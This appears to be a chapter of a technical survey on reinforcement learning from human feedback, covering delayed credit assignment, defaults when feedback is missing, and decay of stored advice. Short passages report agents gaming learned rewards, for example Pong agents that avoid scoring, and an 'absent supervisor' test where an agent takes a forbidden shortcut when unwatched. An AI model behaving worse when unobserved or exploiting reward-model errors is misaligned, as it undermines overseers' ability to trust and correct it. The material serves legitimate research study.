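For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every feedback delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the car takes actions A, B, C and D, each lasting 0.15 seconds, and the trainer presses "approve" just as D ends. D gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds before the press. C began 0.30 seconds before the press, so 0.10 seconds of C falls within the 0.40-second range of possible delays, and C's credit is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A and B fall entirely within the range, so each gets 0.15/0.40 = 0.375.

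The program then compares the response with the credit-weighted average of its predictions. If it predicted ratings of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, the average is 0.3, and an approval worth 1 leaves an error of 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.2, the predictions for A and B each rise by 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.053, and the prediction for C rises by 0.035.

Two of the three actions get credit they did not earn. Over many responses, though, A appears alongside different actions, so the program can work out which of them the trainer likes. If the assumed delays are right and the trainer responds equally often to every action, the predictions that best fit the data are the trainer's true judgements. Learning is slower when the same actions always follow one another, because the data has little in it to distinguish them.

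Trainers who respond more to some actions than others break the second condition. Suppose A was a mistake and B and C were good moves, and the trainer punishes 90% of mistakes and, by error, 10% of good moves. By Bayes' rule, a punishment that arrives as D ends has an 84% chance of being meant for A, 9% for B and 6% for C. TAMER would assign 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, because it uses only the timing. A learner that modelled the trainer's habits, as SABL does, could assign the blame more accurately.

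Nineteen people trained Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents. On average, the agents did better than a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts and about equally well afterwards. Knox and Stone did not test TAMER without credit sharing on this task, so the result does not show how much the sharing helped.

### A fading record of recent actions

COACH, which changes the policy directly, instead uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older actions count for less. At each step, the program multiplies the record by a decay factor λ and adds the newest action. When a response arrives, the program applies it to every action in the record.

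To allow for reaction time, COACH also leaves out a fixed number of the latest steps. Leaving out one step excludes D from the example above. Let g_A be the change to the policy that would make A more likely, and likewise for the other actions. With λ = 0.5, the trace e develops as follows:

- after adding A: e = g_A
- after adding B: e = 0.5 g_A + g_B
- after adding C: e = 0.25 g_A + 0.5 g_B + g_C

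An approval then makes all three actions more likely, and C gets the largest increase.

| Action | Began before the key press | TAMER's credit | Weight in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 s | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.45 s | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.30 s | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 0.15 s | 0 | 0 |

The trace always gives the most credit to the latest action it includes, whereas TAMER can give more credit to an earlier one. The trace also has no cut-off, so actions before A still get some credit.

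COACH can tolerate some misplaced credit. If the teacher was responding to A, the agent's later choice of B did not affect the response. Over many similar occasions, the agent sometimes chooses B and sometimes an alternative, and under COACH's update rule the resulting changes cancel out on average, as long as the policy has barely changed in the meantime. Misplaced credit therefore makes learning noisier, but the agent can still learn about A if A is in the trace. If the program credited only D, the changes would also cancel out, and the agent would learn nothing.

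MacGlashan and colleagues estimate that human feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and COACH skipped the latest six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, when assigning feedback to actions. They set λ to 0.95 for ordinary praise and punishment, which halves an action's weight in about 0.45 seconds, and to 0.9999 for a special reward worth 4 points, which halves it in almost four minutes.

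To teach a sequence, the trainer first trained the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead the robot to a cylinder and gave the special 4-point reward. This reinforced the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping, which the robot could then do without the ball. TAMER credited only actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it failed to learn the sequence, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected.

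Crediting a stretch of behaviour with a trace allows for people's reaction time. Arumugam and colleagues point out that people also watch an agent for a while before judging it, so a trace helps to make use of rare responses too. Their program reuses old responses after the policy has changed, so it stores how likely the agent was to choose each action at the time.

### What traces can learn from

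Different teachers can mean different things by the same key press. Shah and colleagues studied three kinds of feedback, which they call reward feedback (the action's immediate result), policy feedback (1 for the action the teacher wanted, 0 for any other) and advantage feedback.

E-COACH, their version of COACH that can learn from all three, keeps a trace that does not fade within an attempt, and multiplies the response at step t by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an attempt consists of A, B and C, with responses f₁, f₂ and f₃. Leaving out the learning rate, the total change to the policy is

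g_A f₁ + γ (g_A + g_B) f₂ + γ² (g_A + g_B + g_C) f₃

Grouping the terms by action gives

g_A (f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃) + γ g_B (f₂ + γf₃) + γ² g_C f₃

The agent reinforces each action according to the teacher's response to it plus the discounted responses that follow. With reward feedback, this sum estimates the action's Q-value, which the agent needs to choose well. With policy feedback, the agent gets the highest total only by taking the action the teacher wants at every step. With advantage feedback, later responses average out to zero because they are measured relative to the agent's usual behaviour, so the sum for each action averages to that action's advantage.

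E-COACH may still settle on a policy that is only better than similar policies, not the best possible one. The table compares it with other methods:

| Method | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| COACH | Can settle on a poor policy | Can settle on a poor policy | Should converge |
| TAMER | Fails | Learns if it explores enough | No proof; had difficulty in a test |
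| Q-learning | Converges to the best policy | Converges to the teacher's policy | No proof; worked in a test |

The tests used a 10 × 10 grid, with ten agents per method. TAMER fails under reward feedback because it does not add up future rewards, so it takes small rewards now and misses larger ones later. This failure may seldom matter in practice, since Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people do not usually give reward feedback.

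The proofs show that a trace can handle feedback with different meanings if the teacher responds consistently. They do not cover delays in human reactions, because they assume that each response arrives right after its action.

### Feedback that is both late and missing

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested agents with a simulated teacher that gave feedback late, skipped some steps and eventually stopped. In one task, the agent had to find a goal in an 8 × 8 maze. In the other, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. The teacher gave +1 for a move that reduced the number of squares between the agent and its target, ignoring walls, and −1 for any other move, so it could punish a necessary detour.

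A response arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% and two steps late 10%. The learners that allowed for delay weren't given these figures and treated all three delays as equally likely.

DQN-TAMER trains two neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values from the task's own reward, and Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, predicts the teacher's feedback. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions, and the weight on the teacher's feedback shrinks over time.

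Arakawa and colleagues compared this method with each model alone, and with a DQN that added the teacher's feedback to the task's reward. In the maze, adding the feedback helped when it arrived immediately, but with delays the agent did about as well as one with no teacher. This is consistent with 70% of the responses being attached to the wrong step. Rarer feedback slowed every method that used it, and Deep TAMER did especially badly. When the teacher left after 30 attempts, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task's reward and did best in both games.

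In a demonstration, a small robot car learned to navigate a maze from a person's facial expressions, although the program misread about 15% of them. However, the comparisons between methods all used simulated teachers. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that people give more praise than punishment and change their feedback as the agent changes, so the simulated results may not carry over to human teachers. The simulated delays were also limited to two steps.

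### When the same person reacts at different times

A supervisor's takeovers can vary in timing far more than key presses in a simple game. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the second operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames, and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

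The operators were watching identical footage, so differences in the robot's behaviour can't explain this. No fixed delay would match such takeovers to the right actions, even for one person.

GAINS, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, doesn't try to estimate the delay. Like RLIF, it penalizes the step just before a takeover with a reward of −1. It also gives +10 for completing the task. Because the timing of takeovers is inconsistent, the same action in the same state may lead to a penalty on one occasion and not on another. GAINS therefore learns a distribution of possible returns (total future rewards) for each action, whereas RLIF learns only the average.

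Suppose one action leads to a return of 9 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always leads to 4. Both average 4, so RLIF rates them equally. GAINS chooses actions by comparing the averages of the lower part of each action's return distribution. If it uses the lower half, the first action scores −1 and the second scores 4, so it chooses the second. This steers the robot away from actions that sometimes lead to takeovers or accidents.

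Overall, GAINS had a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's. In a simulated task that required pushing three boxes into place, it reached 94% success, 44% higher than RLIF. On two real robot arms, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, it passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the operator could not see the plug well enough to intervene at the right time.

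RLIF received the same success reward and accident penalty to make the comparison fairer. With its original reward, RLIF did about as well for 3,000 steps when the robot had to open a cabinet, then quickly got worse because it was learning to avoid takeovers without any incentive to finish the task.

Learning a distribution explains only part of GAINS's advantage. In the box task, removing the cautious rule for choosing actions lowered success by 13.4%, and removing an adjustment that helps the program learn from large, rare rewards lowered it by 30.7%. In simulation, people decided when to take over, but trained programs supplied the corrections. Zhang and colleagues had trained those programs with GAINS for the two tasks where GAINS had its clearest advantage, which may have favoured it.

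### A penalty that shrinks with distance

RLIF and GAINS place the whole penalty on the last step before a takeover. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread it over the last three. Their robot starts with a policy learned from 20 demonstrations, which stays fixed, and learns a correction to add to each of its actions. The program lowers the reward for the action i steps before the last one by

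0.05 × 0.6^i

The robot's last action before a takeover gets a penalty of 0.05, the one before it 0.03, and the one before that 0.018. Earlier actions get smaller penalties because they are less certain to have contributed to the problem. Penalties apply only before the first two takeovers in each attempt, so they total at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Without this limit, the penalties in an attempt with many takeovers could outweigh the reward for success.

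Iavorskaia and colleagues trained a robot to put a peg in a hole with and without the penalty. The robot reached 100% success in 8 minutes with the penalty, but only 92% after 30 minutes without it, when it still needed regular help. Imitating the operator's corrections mattered more than the penalty, since success reached only 20% when the robot didn't imitate them.

The full method also did well on harder tasks. After up to 45 minutes of training, it routed and plugged in a cable 88% of the time with two cameras and 100% of the time with three. HIL-SERL, which learned the whole policy from the same 20 demonstrations, never succeeded.

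These tests show that penalising the actions before a takeover helped on one task, but they don't show that a shrinking penalty works better than an equal one. The robot acted seven times per second, so the three penalised actions cover only 0.43 seconds. The second operator in the video study sometimes varied by more than 3 seconds. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over after progress has stalled. In those cases, the cause may lie well before the last three actions.

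### Mistaking a delay for silence

A late response creates a further problem for a learner that interprets silence. If the learner decides too early that no response to an action is coming, it draws a conclusion about that action from the silence, and then credits the response to a different action when it arrives.

Take the teacher from the SABL example, who responds to 86% of correct actions and 14% of wrong ones, and suppose that delays are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The table shows how strongly the lack of a response suggests that an action was wrong, if it was as likely to be right as wrong to begin with:

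| Time since the action began | Share of responses that would have arrived | No response yet, correct action | No response yet, wrong action | Odds that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.30 s | 25% | 79% | 97% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.45 s | 63% | 46% | 91% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.60 s | 100% | 14% | 86% | 6 to 1 |

If a learner treated silence as final after 0.15 seconds, it would count every action as probably wrong, at odds of 6 to 1, including actions that were about to earn praise. The virtual dog in Loftin and colleagues' experiments moved every two seconds, which gave most responses time to arrive. A car that acts every 0.15 seconds would have to wait four steps before drawing the same conclusion from silence. Even then, silence would be much weaker evidence than the table suggests, because no teacher could respond to most actions at that speed.

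TAMER and COACH avoid this mistake because they don't learn from silence. EIL is more likely to make it, because it treats a robot's uncorrected steps as good enough unless they come shortly before a takeover. If a supervisor reacts late, the robot's error may fall outside that period, and EIL then counts it as good enough. A longer period would include the error, but EIL would then also count some good actions as bad.

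Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested this with people supervising a simulated car. Some supervisors missed a problem, and others saw it but waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers compared EIL with HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, and with their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). The table shows how often the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side after training:

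| Method | Motorway | Roundabout | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the motorway, EIL drove fastest and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, which made EIL rate risky driving too highly. In the other two settings, EIL failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger, so treating the absence of a takeover as approval was not always harmful.

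In LfDI, the supervisor grades how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that the supervisor could not prevent. The program treats the grade as the amount of error the supervisor was tolerating. Suppose the supervisor takes over in one stretch of driving while tolerating errors up to level 2, and leaves a second stretch alone while tolerating errors only up to level 1. The first stretch must have been worse. If the supervisor was tolerating errors up to level 3 during the second stretch, it could have been better or worse than the first, so the program doesn't compare them. The program can therefore learn more from an attentive supervisor's silence than from a distracted one's.

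The grades need to be reasonably accurate. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the level of tolerance they had asked supervisors to aim for, the motorway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, which was still lower than HG-DAgger's.

A program that learns from grades can't correct for every reason a supervisor waits. Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well robots learned. They told their operator to demonstrate the full task in the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot went badly off course, the operator was to let it explore until time ran out, and to take over again only after five failures in a row. A program would be wrong to read this silence as either approval or a slow reaction.

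Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of delay on its own, using a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated supervisor. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when takeovers came promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. LfDI scored 3,863 with the long delays, recovering about 60% of the points HG-DAgger lost to them.

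## What should the agent do on a step with no response?

However a program records a missing response, the agent still has to act on the next step. What it does when no advice has come is its default action. Five defaults are in use:

| Default | What the agent does | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its own policy | Acts as an ordinary reinforcement learner | The task has a reward of its own, and the agent can afford mistakes |
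| Continue the last advice | Repeats the latest recommendation for a set number of steps | The right action seldom changes from one step to the next |
| Act on a predicted response | Consults a learned model of the teacher's judgements | New states resemble those the teacher has judged |
| Keep to approved actions when alone | Tries new actions only while someone watches | The agent can tell when someone is watching, and past approvals were correct |
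| Wait | Pauses until a response or a person arrives | The task can stand still |

On a step with no response, Advise and the Mountain Car agents follow their own policy, while TAMER acts on the responses it predicts. An agent can also reuse stored advice when it reaches a similar state, as in Liang and Cruz's method.

### Advice as a push

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) treats each piece of advice as a push on a moving object. The agent keeps going in the advised direction until "friction" stops it, and then its own learning algorithm takes over again. Friction is implemented as a limit, S, on how many steps the agent follows each piece of advice, so higher friction means a smaller S. To choose S, a designer decides how many seconds should pass between pieces of advice (Krening suggests starting with two to eight) and multiplies by the number of steps the agent takes per second.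 For example, if the agent takes two steps per second and the teacher should speak every three seconds, S is 6.

On each step, the agent uses the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the teacher has just given advice, follow it.
2. If the latest advice has not yet run for S steps, repeat it.
3. If this state has stored advice, follow that.
4. Otherwise, act on the agent's own policy.

The program stores each instruction for the state in which the teacher gave it. It also stores the instruction for every state where the agent repeats it, unless that state already has advice.

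Krening and Feigh (2019), in a later version of the same paper, tested the method in a grid world where an agent has to find an injured person and take them to an exit, past a radiation leak. With S = 5, two instructions from a simulated teacher are enough:

| Steps | Teacher | Agent | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Down" | Moves down | "Down" for the first square |
| 2–5 | Silent | Keeps moving down | "Down" for the next four squares |
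| 6 | "Right" | Moves right | "Right" for the corner square |
| 7–10 | Silent | Keeps moving right | "Right" for the next four squares |

The agent finished in 10 steps, with a reward of 102, in every episode. With four instructions, it instead took a 12-step route further from the radiation, with a reward of 100. A pure reinforcement learner would eventually abandon the longer route to gain the two points, even if its teacher preferred that route.

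Continuing an instruction can also take the agent too far. When the simulated teacher gave advice on 20% of steps, agents with S = 5 did better at first than agents with S = 1, but later earned less because they kept walking into walls. Suppose there is a wall below the corner square in the example, and S is 7. If the teacher doesn't speak at step 6, the agent pushes against the wall and stores "down" for the corner. It does this again whenever it reaches that square, because stored advice takes priority over its own policy. If the teacher speaks on one step in five, the agent wastes four steps on average before the next instruction, which it may also carry too far.

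Krening and Feigh blame the simulated teacher, arguing that a person would see the agent hitting a wall and correct it immediately. This is reasonable if the teacher is watching, but an agent whose teacher has left would get no such correction.

### What human teachers thought of it

Krening and Feigh compared the method with policy shaping, the label-based approach behind Advise. In simulation, an agent that received advice on 20% of steps learned faster than a policy-shaping agent that received labels on 98% of steps. Continuing the advice may explain this result, but so may two other differences. Advice carries more information than a label, and the agent always obeyed stored advice, whereas a label only made an action more or less likely.

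Twenty-four people then trained both agents by voice. They rated the Newtonian agent as less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer in how it used their input. They spent less time training it, and it earned more reward, although the number of instructions did not differ significantly between the two agents. When participants explained their frustration, they mentioned feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, and having to wait for it to act on what they said. They did not mention reward or training time.

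The study compares two complete teaching methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of continuing advice. One agent needed only four words, while the other used software trained on film reviews to classify free-form comments such as "That's great" as positive or negative. Misread comments could have caused some of the frustration.

*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) came closer to isolating it. People guided agents through mazes in the video game Minecraft, with 24 participants in one experiment and 30 in another that added a water hazard. Each person trained four agents. The first followed each instruction for five steps unless interrupted, the second followed it for one step, the third paused for two seconds and then followed it for one step, and the fourth obeyed only 60% of the time.

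The five-step agent was the easiest to understand. It needed the least advice in the maze with water but not in the maze without it, possibly because people there interrupted it to change its direction. The one-step agent earned the most reward in both mazes, but Srivastava and colleagues report significant differences in reward only between the agent that sometimes disobeyed and the other three. Repeating an instruction therefore did not clearly improve results. Ignoring instructions clearly did harm, since the agent that sometimes disobeyed earned less reward and received the worst ratings.

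### When continuing makes no sense

Repeating "left" usually works in Mountain Car, but repeating an instruction fails for actions that only need to be done once. Frazier and Riedl (2019), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, encountered this problem with an agent that could walk forward, turn left, turn right or turn around. If it repeats "turn left" for four steps, it ends up facing the way it started.

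They solved this by having the teacher give compass directions. When the agent hears "north", it turns north if necessary and then walks forward for two steps. The program therefore repeats the walking but not the turn. A designer could do the same in other tasks by asking for advice about a goal that takes several steps to reach.

The agent had to reach a character on the far side of a 20 × 20 map, partly through a hedge corridor where many positions look almost identical. An agent that learns from images can easily get lost there, because similar views may require different actions. A simulated teacher gave advice on 5% or 1% of steps, and the advice was correct either always or half the time. Frazier and Riedl compared the Newtonian agent with one that used each piece of advice only once. Both agents used advice only when they had low confidence in their own policy.

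The Newtonian agent learned faster, spent less time along the walls, and moved through the corridor more evenly. Both agents learned much faster than one with no teacher. Frequent advice worked better than rare advice, and even advice that was wrong half the time was better than none. The agent continued each instruction for only two steps, so it could not go far on a wrong one. The experiment does not test longer limits or how well human teachers manage with compass directions.

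### Predicting what the teacher would say

An agent can fill in missing responses with a model of the teacher. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that such a model can supply almost all of an agent's feedback. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which the agent behaved better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give every step a predicted reward that would explain these choices:

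P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in clips 1 and 2. If they are 3 and 2, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person chooses clip 2, the program adjusts the model to lower R₁ relative to R₂. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted rewards without waiting for a person to respond.

The method also treated a neutral answer differently from a missing one. If a person marked two clips as equally good, the program trained the model to predict that each was equally likely to be preferred. If the person could not tell which was better, the program left the pair out of the training data.

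People compared clips from less than 1% of the agent's experience. In the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips covered at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55%. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. The Atari results were more mixed.

Christiano and colleagues spread the comparisons over the whole of training but asked for more at the start. In Atari, they collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's behavior, then reduced the rate roughly in proportion to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames played. The rate fell to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The early labels gave the agent a usable reward model, and the later ones covered states the agent reached only after improving. Human contractors labeled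 at an uneven pace that only roughly matched the schedule, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this concentrated too many labels in narrow parts of the games.

When all the labels came at the beginning, the agents sometimes learned strange behaviour. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no one was there to label the new behaviour. An agent whose teacher leaves early faces the same problem.

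### Errors in states nobody has judged

The agent's search for high rewards makes a model's errors worse. Suppose 100 behaviours the teacher has never seen are all worth 0, and the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 2.5 on average. An agent that looks for the best prediction will choose the behaviour with that prediction over a familiar one correctly rated at 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how a learned reward may be wrong where labels are scarce and how optimising it can amplify the errors.

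One partial remedy is to train several reward models and average their predictions, as Christiano and colleagues did with three. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), this makes predictions more reliable in unfamiliar situations but does not remove every blind spot that an agent could exploit. If the same kind of example is missing from every model's training data, the models may all make the same mistake.

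*Position* (2026) argues that reward models for robots lack examples of bad behaviour in particular. The models it examined gave high rewards to robots that appeared to be making progress, even when people found the way they did the task unacceptable. The paper proposes collecting data on failures. A teacher who praises good moves and ignores mistakes would leave the same gap, because few mistakes would be labelled.

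Other recent methods try to make each response cover more states. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) predicts where the agent was heading when a person took over, and applies the person's preference to the predicted states too. Looking further ahead narrows the gap between the states the agent visits and those with labels, but the correction may not suit a state many steps away. *GIFT* (2026) bases the reward on what the person was trying to achieve, so the reward depends less on incidental features of the training examples.

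A model can also be wrong about familiar behaviour if the teacher's standards have changed. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people rated agents continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. A neural network learned to predict the ratings and replaced each person after ten minutes. Success rates were up to 30% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But a pointer left in one place still produces a rating on every step, so the data may not show when someone has stopped paying attention.

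Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the same ratings and found that similar behaviour often received very different scores. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first, but later expect it to go straight for the goal. Suppose a person first rates exploring 0.8 and standing still 0.5, then later rates heading towards the treasure 0.3 and exploring −0.2. A model that averages these scores rates exploring at 0.3 and standing still at 0.5, although the person always preferred exploring.

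Ji and Chen therefore compare only behaviour within the same window of about five seconds. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs, and the program treats a pair as a tie if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. In the example, the comparisons rank heading for the treasure above exploring, and exploring above standing still. When the original feedback was good, agents trained this way did better after the person left than agents trained on predicted scores. Combining the models of many evaluators gave good results even when some of them were unreliable, but this would not be possible for a household robot with one owner.

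### Exploring only when someone is watching

In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) start from the risk of letting a robot experiment alone. A robot looking for better ways to put away cups could leave broken glass all over the kitchen. They want the robot to use a method its owner has approved when it is alone, even if a better one exists, and to try alternatives when the owner can watch.

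The attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS) algorithm keeps two lists for each state, one of actions the teacher has seen and one of approved actions, which have more positive than negative labels. While the teacher is watching, the robot has a 50% chance of favouring an action the teacher has not seen, and otherwise favours an approved one. When the teacher is not watching, it chooses only from approved actions. If the list it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping.

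In a simulation, a robot had to push a cup to a goal at the edge of a table. It gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 125 if the cup fell, and lost 1 for most other moves. The simulated teacher responded to 90% of the actions it watched. When the teacher watched for two sessions of ten episodes out of 100, AMPS collected 44% more reward than policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and 6% when it always watched, because policy shaping then received more labels too.

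A test with a real robot was less conclusive. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues analysed data from ten people, each of whom taught one version of the robot and spent part of the session behind a curtain. Over the first 20 episodes, the difference in reward was negligible (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued the training in simulation without a teacher, AMPS did better, but not significantly (p = 0.085). In both tests, the researchers told the program when the teacher was paying attention. A home robot would have to work this out itself, and might start experimenting because it mistook someone in the room looking at a phone for an attentive teacher.

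AMPS makes the robot more cautious when nobody is watching. The "absent supervisor" test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also concerns agents that change their behaviour when alone, but it is designed to detect those that behave worse. In that test, an agent that maximises reward learns to take a forbidden shortcut when alone, because the penalty then disappears. In the cup task, the penalty for a fall is 125 points whether or not anyone is there.

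### Waiting for an answer

The real robot in the AMPS study paused after each action to give people time to respond. If no one responded within a time limit, it recorded "no response" and carried on. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that can call for a person and then waits until its camera detects someone in front of the table.

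A pause matters little to a robot whose actions take about a minute each, but a moving car may not be able to stop safely. In Srivastava and colleagues' mazes, people accepted a two-second delay. When there was water to avoid, they found the agent with this delay the least frustrating of the four, but it took much longer to train than the agent that responded immediately.

### If the teacher never returns, or was wrong

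The defaults differ most when the teacher leaves for good or when the teacher's last response was a mistake:

| Default | The teacher never returns | The last response was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its own policy | Learning continues if the task has its own reward | Bad advice costs one step; a bad label slightly shifts later choices |
| Continue the last advice | The agent returns to its own policy after S steps | The agent repeats the error for up to S steps, or indefinitely if it stores the advice |
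| Act on a predicted response | Learning continues, but nobody corrects the model in new states | One error among many labels has little effect; a repeated error becomes part of the reward |
| Keep to approved actions when alone | The agent stays with familiar actions and may never find better ones | The agent may repeat a wrongly approved action every time it is alone |
| Wait | The agent stops for good, unless there is a time limit | The pause does no harm, but the error remains afterwards |

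Following its own policy is the agent's safest protection against bad advice, but only if the task provides a reward. Without a reward, the agent can learn only from the teacher's past responses, as with Deep TAMER after its simulated teacher left.

Stored advice and approved actions can be dangerous because both can prevent the agent from using what it learns. The Newtonian agent would keep pushing against its wall indefinitely if nobody came back, however low its Q-value for that move became. If a teacher mistakenly approved a push that sends the cup off the table, and approved nothing else in that state, AMPS would repeat the push on every unsupervised visit and lose 125 points each time. The simulated teacher in the AMPS study never gave a wrong label, so the experiment did not test the effect of such mistakes.

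A time limit is enough to keep an agent from waiting or continuing an instruction indefinitely. Stored advice and past approvals need a different safeguard, such as letting the agent overrule them once it learns from its own experience that they lead to bad results.

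## How long should old advice be followed?

If an agent discards each piece of advice after one use, its teacher must repeat the advice whenever the same situation comes up. Storing the advice saves the teacher this work, but it also preserves the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right 95% of the time and an agent visits a certain state 20 times. If the teacher gives fresh advice on every visit, the agent receives about one wrong recommendation. If the agent stores the first recommendation and always obeys it, it makes either no mistakes in that state or 20. It also never tries another action there, so it cannot discover that the advice was wrong.

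Newtonian Action Advice always follows stored advice, so it carries this risk. In most other methods, the agent relies heavily on advice at first and less as its own policy improves.

### Influence that rises and decays

Action biasing and control sharing, two of the methods tested against Advise, use a number B to set how much past feedback counts. In both, the program keeps a record H(s, a) of the teacher's feedback on each action.

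- In action biasing, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a).
- In control sharing, the agent takes the action with the highest H(s, a) with probability B, or always if B is 1 or more. Otherwise it chooses in its usual way.

With Griffith and colleagues' settings, an action's B rises by 1 when the teacher responds to it and decays by 0.001 on all other steps. If this decay is a subtraction, one response gives the teacher's record full control at first, half control after 500 steps and none after 1,000. Ten responses in quick succession raise B to about 10, and a control-sharing agent then follows only the record for about 9,000 steps.

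Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, let the influence of training spread to nearby states. Their program divides the possible states into overlapping regions and keeps a number e, between 0 and 1, for each region. This number rises while someone trains the agent in that region, and shrinks by a constant factor on steps without training. The influence of the teacher's record in a given state is

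β = c × Σ eᵢ fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ measures how strongly the state belongs to region i, and c is a constant. Suppose a state belongs 80% to a region with a lot of recent training (e = 1) and 20% to one with none (e = 0). With c = 1, β is 0.8, so a control-sharing agent follows the teacher's record 80% of the time.

### Probabilistic policy reuse

Knox and Stone point out that control sharing is equivalent to an older technique, probabilistic policy reuse. Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, designed it to help an agent learn a new task with a policy from an earlier one. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, by Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, applies it to a teacher's advice. On each step:

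1. If the teacher recommends an action, the agent takes it and stores it for that state.
2. If the teacher is silent but the state has stored advice, the agent follows this advice with probability p.
3. In all other cases, the agent acts on its own policy, with some random exploration.

The reuse probability p starts at 80% and decreases by "5% each episode". Bignold and colleagues do not specify whether this means multiplying p by 0.95 or subtracting five percentage points, and the two give very different schedules:

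| Episodes completed | p, multiplied by 0.95 each time | p, reduced by 5 points each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 62% | 55% |
| 10 | 48% | 30% |
| 16 | 35% | 0% |
| 50 | 6% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0% |

If the agent visits an advised state once per episode, it will follow the stored advice there about 16 times in total under multiplication but only about 7 times under subtraction.

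Other researchers are more explicit. Fernández and Veloso multiply the probability of following the old policy by 0.95 after every step and reset it to 1 at the start of each episode. Their agent begins every episode by following the old policy, follows it about half the time by the fourteenth step, and has almost stopped by the hundredth. Because this schedule repeats in every episode, a bad old policy would spoil the start of each one. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* instead lowers the probability of following a policy trained on human feedback linearly from 1 to 0 over 125,000 steps.

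Good advice can still help the agent after p has fallen to zero. The agent updates its Q-values after every action, including those a teacher recommended, so its own policy should come to prefer the recommendations that worked. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) call the simplest version of this approach decision biasing. Advice affects only the agent's actions, and the agent learns from the results. Probabilistic policy reuse also remembers advice, so one recommendation can affect many decisions.

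### How stored praise can change the goal

Stored evaluations can also cause a problem by changing which policy earns the most reward. If the program adds the teacher's past approval to the reward each time the agent repeats an action, the agent can keep collecting that extra reward after the teacher has gone.

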